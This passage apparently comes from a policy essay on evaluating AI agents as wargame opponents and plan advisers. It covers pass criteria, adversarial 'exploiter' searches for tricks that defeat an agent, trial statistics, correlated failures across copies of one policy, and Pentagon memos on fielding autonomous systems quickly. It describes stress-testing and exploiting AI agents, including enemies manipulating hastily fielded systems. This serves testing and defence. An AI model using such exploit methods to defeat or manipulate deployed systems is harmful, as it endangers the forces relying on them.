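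No official rule sets pass marks for these roles. The following ones are a reasonable start:

| Test | Training opponent | Adviser on plans |
|---|---|---|
| Games with people | Students win between 20% and 60% | Its plans survive red teams better than the staff's own plans |
| Plausibility | Experts accept most moves as ones the adversary might make | Officers can trace the assumptions behind each step |
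| Exploiter | May win, if students rarely find its trick | Must not defeat the agent's plan more easily than the staff's |
| Perturbed simulator | Play remains sensible | Plan keeps its advantage throughout the plausible range |
| Independent simulator | Needed only if the agent will play there | Always needed |
| Fallback | Instructor takes control of Red | Staff keeps a plan made without the agent |

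The exploiter's task depends on how the agent will be used. If the agent is a training opponent, the exploiter searches for tricks that students might discover. If the agent is an adviser, the exploiter plays the enemy and must be free to choose any reply as it searches for one that defeats the recommended plan.

Comparing the adviser's plans with the staff's own is slow. Two similar staffs could work on each problem, one with the agent and one without, and a red team could attack both plans without knowing which was which. With 20 problems, the aided plan would have to do better in at least 15 to rule out luck at the usual 95% confidence. It would have an 80% chance of doing so only if its true success rate against the unaided plan were four in five, so a trial of this size could miss a modest but useful improvement.

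### Objections and replies

If a navy follows an agent's plan and wins, nobody can replay the war with a different plan to see whether the agent's advice helped. Running more simulated games does not remove this limit on validation. A staff can still reject a plan that fails in a second simulator or against a red team, but passing those tests does not show that a plan will win.

Human planners' plans can't be tested repeatedly against real outcomes either, and staffs still accept them after checking what they can. This comparison supports using the agent as one more source of plans, but it doesn't justify trusting those plans more because the agent has won a million simulated battles.

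A finite search can't prove that an agent has no flaws. If the search finds none, the owner learns only that certain methods failed within the declared budget. An enemy with a better method or more luck might succeed with a smaller one. The result is still useful for choosing between two agents, provided both have faced the same search.

Testers should also run that search against the current scripted opponent. Gorton and colleagues report that the simulated aircraft that pilots now train against are predictable, and that instructors have to control many of the aircraft's actions by hand. An agent with a flaw that takes a month of computing to find could easily be a better training opponent than a script that students can predict after a few games.

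The comparison with human commanders is less favourable to the agent. Different people have different blind spots and can adapt after one surprise, while every copy of a frozen policy makes the same mistakes. If a trick had a 20% chance of fooling each of ten commanders, and they judged independently, the chance that it fooled all ten would be about one in 10 million. If ten ships used the same policy, a trick with a 20% chance of working on that policy could defeat all ten 20% of the time. Human commanders share training and doctrine, so their mistakes are not fully independent either, but a fair comparison still has to consider both the failure rate and how often failures happen together.

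The objection that carries most weight with governments is that testing takes time, and a rival may not take that time. The Bloomberg report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, describes revised US targeting doctrine that cites the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI as possible reasons to adopt fully autonomous systems. Under a September 2026 memo on defences against drones, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo also requires officials to reuse other organisations' test results and allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

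Those rules make sense when drones are already attacking a base. A wargame opponent is seldom needed so urgently, and computers can do much of the testing while officers do other work. Interim approval would suit such an agent, since a college could use it for training while testers continued to examine it as an adviser. Reusing results is reasonable if the policy, hardware and purpose are unchanged. The memo also bars repeated safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk. Without testing, it is hard to tell which changes to a neural network are material, because brief retraining can alter its play in situations nobody has examined.

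Fielding agents quickly is also a military risk if it leaves flaws for an enemy to find. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline for revising the weapons directive, partly on the grounds that foreign adversaries could deliberately cause incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He also questioned whether the government had sufficiently analyzed the risks to US forces. A rival that skips testing may field its agents sooner, but it takes the same risk.

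The Pentagon is now choosing autonomous systems partly by competition. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which two officials wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the department expands. A competition can reject weak systems quickly, but if the entrants face only each other, it rewards a high win rate, which does not show that a system is hard to exploit. The KataGo version that won most of its direct games against a hardened version was also easier to exploit. The organisers could reduce this problem at little cost by offering a prize for beating the leading system, open to opponents trained solely to beat it.
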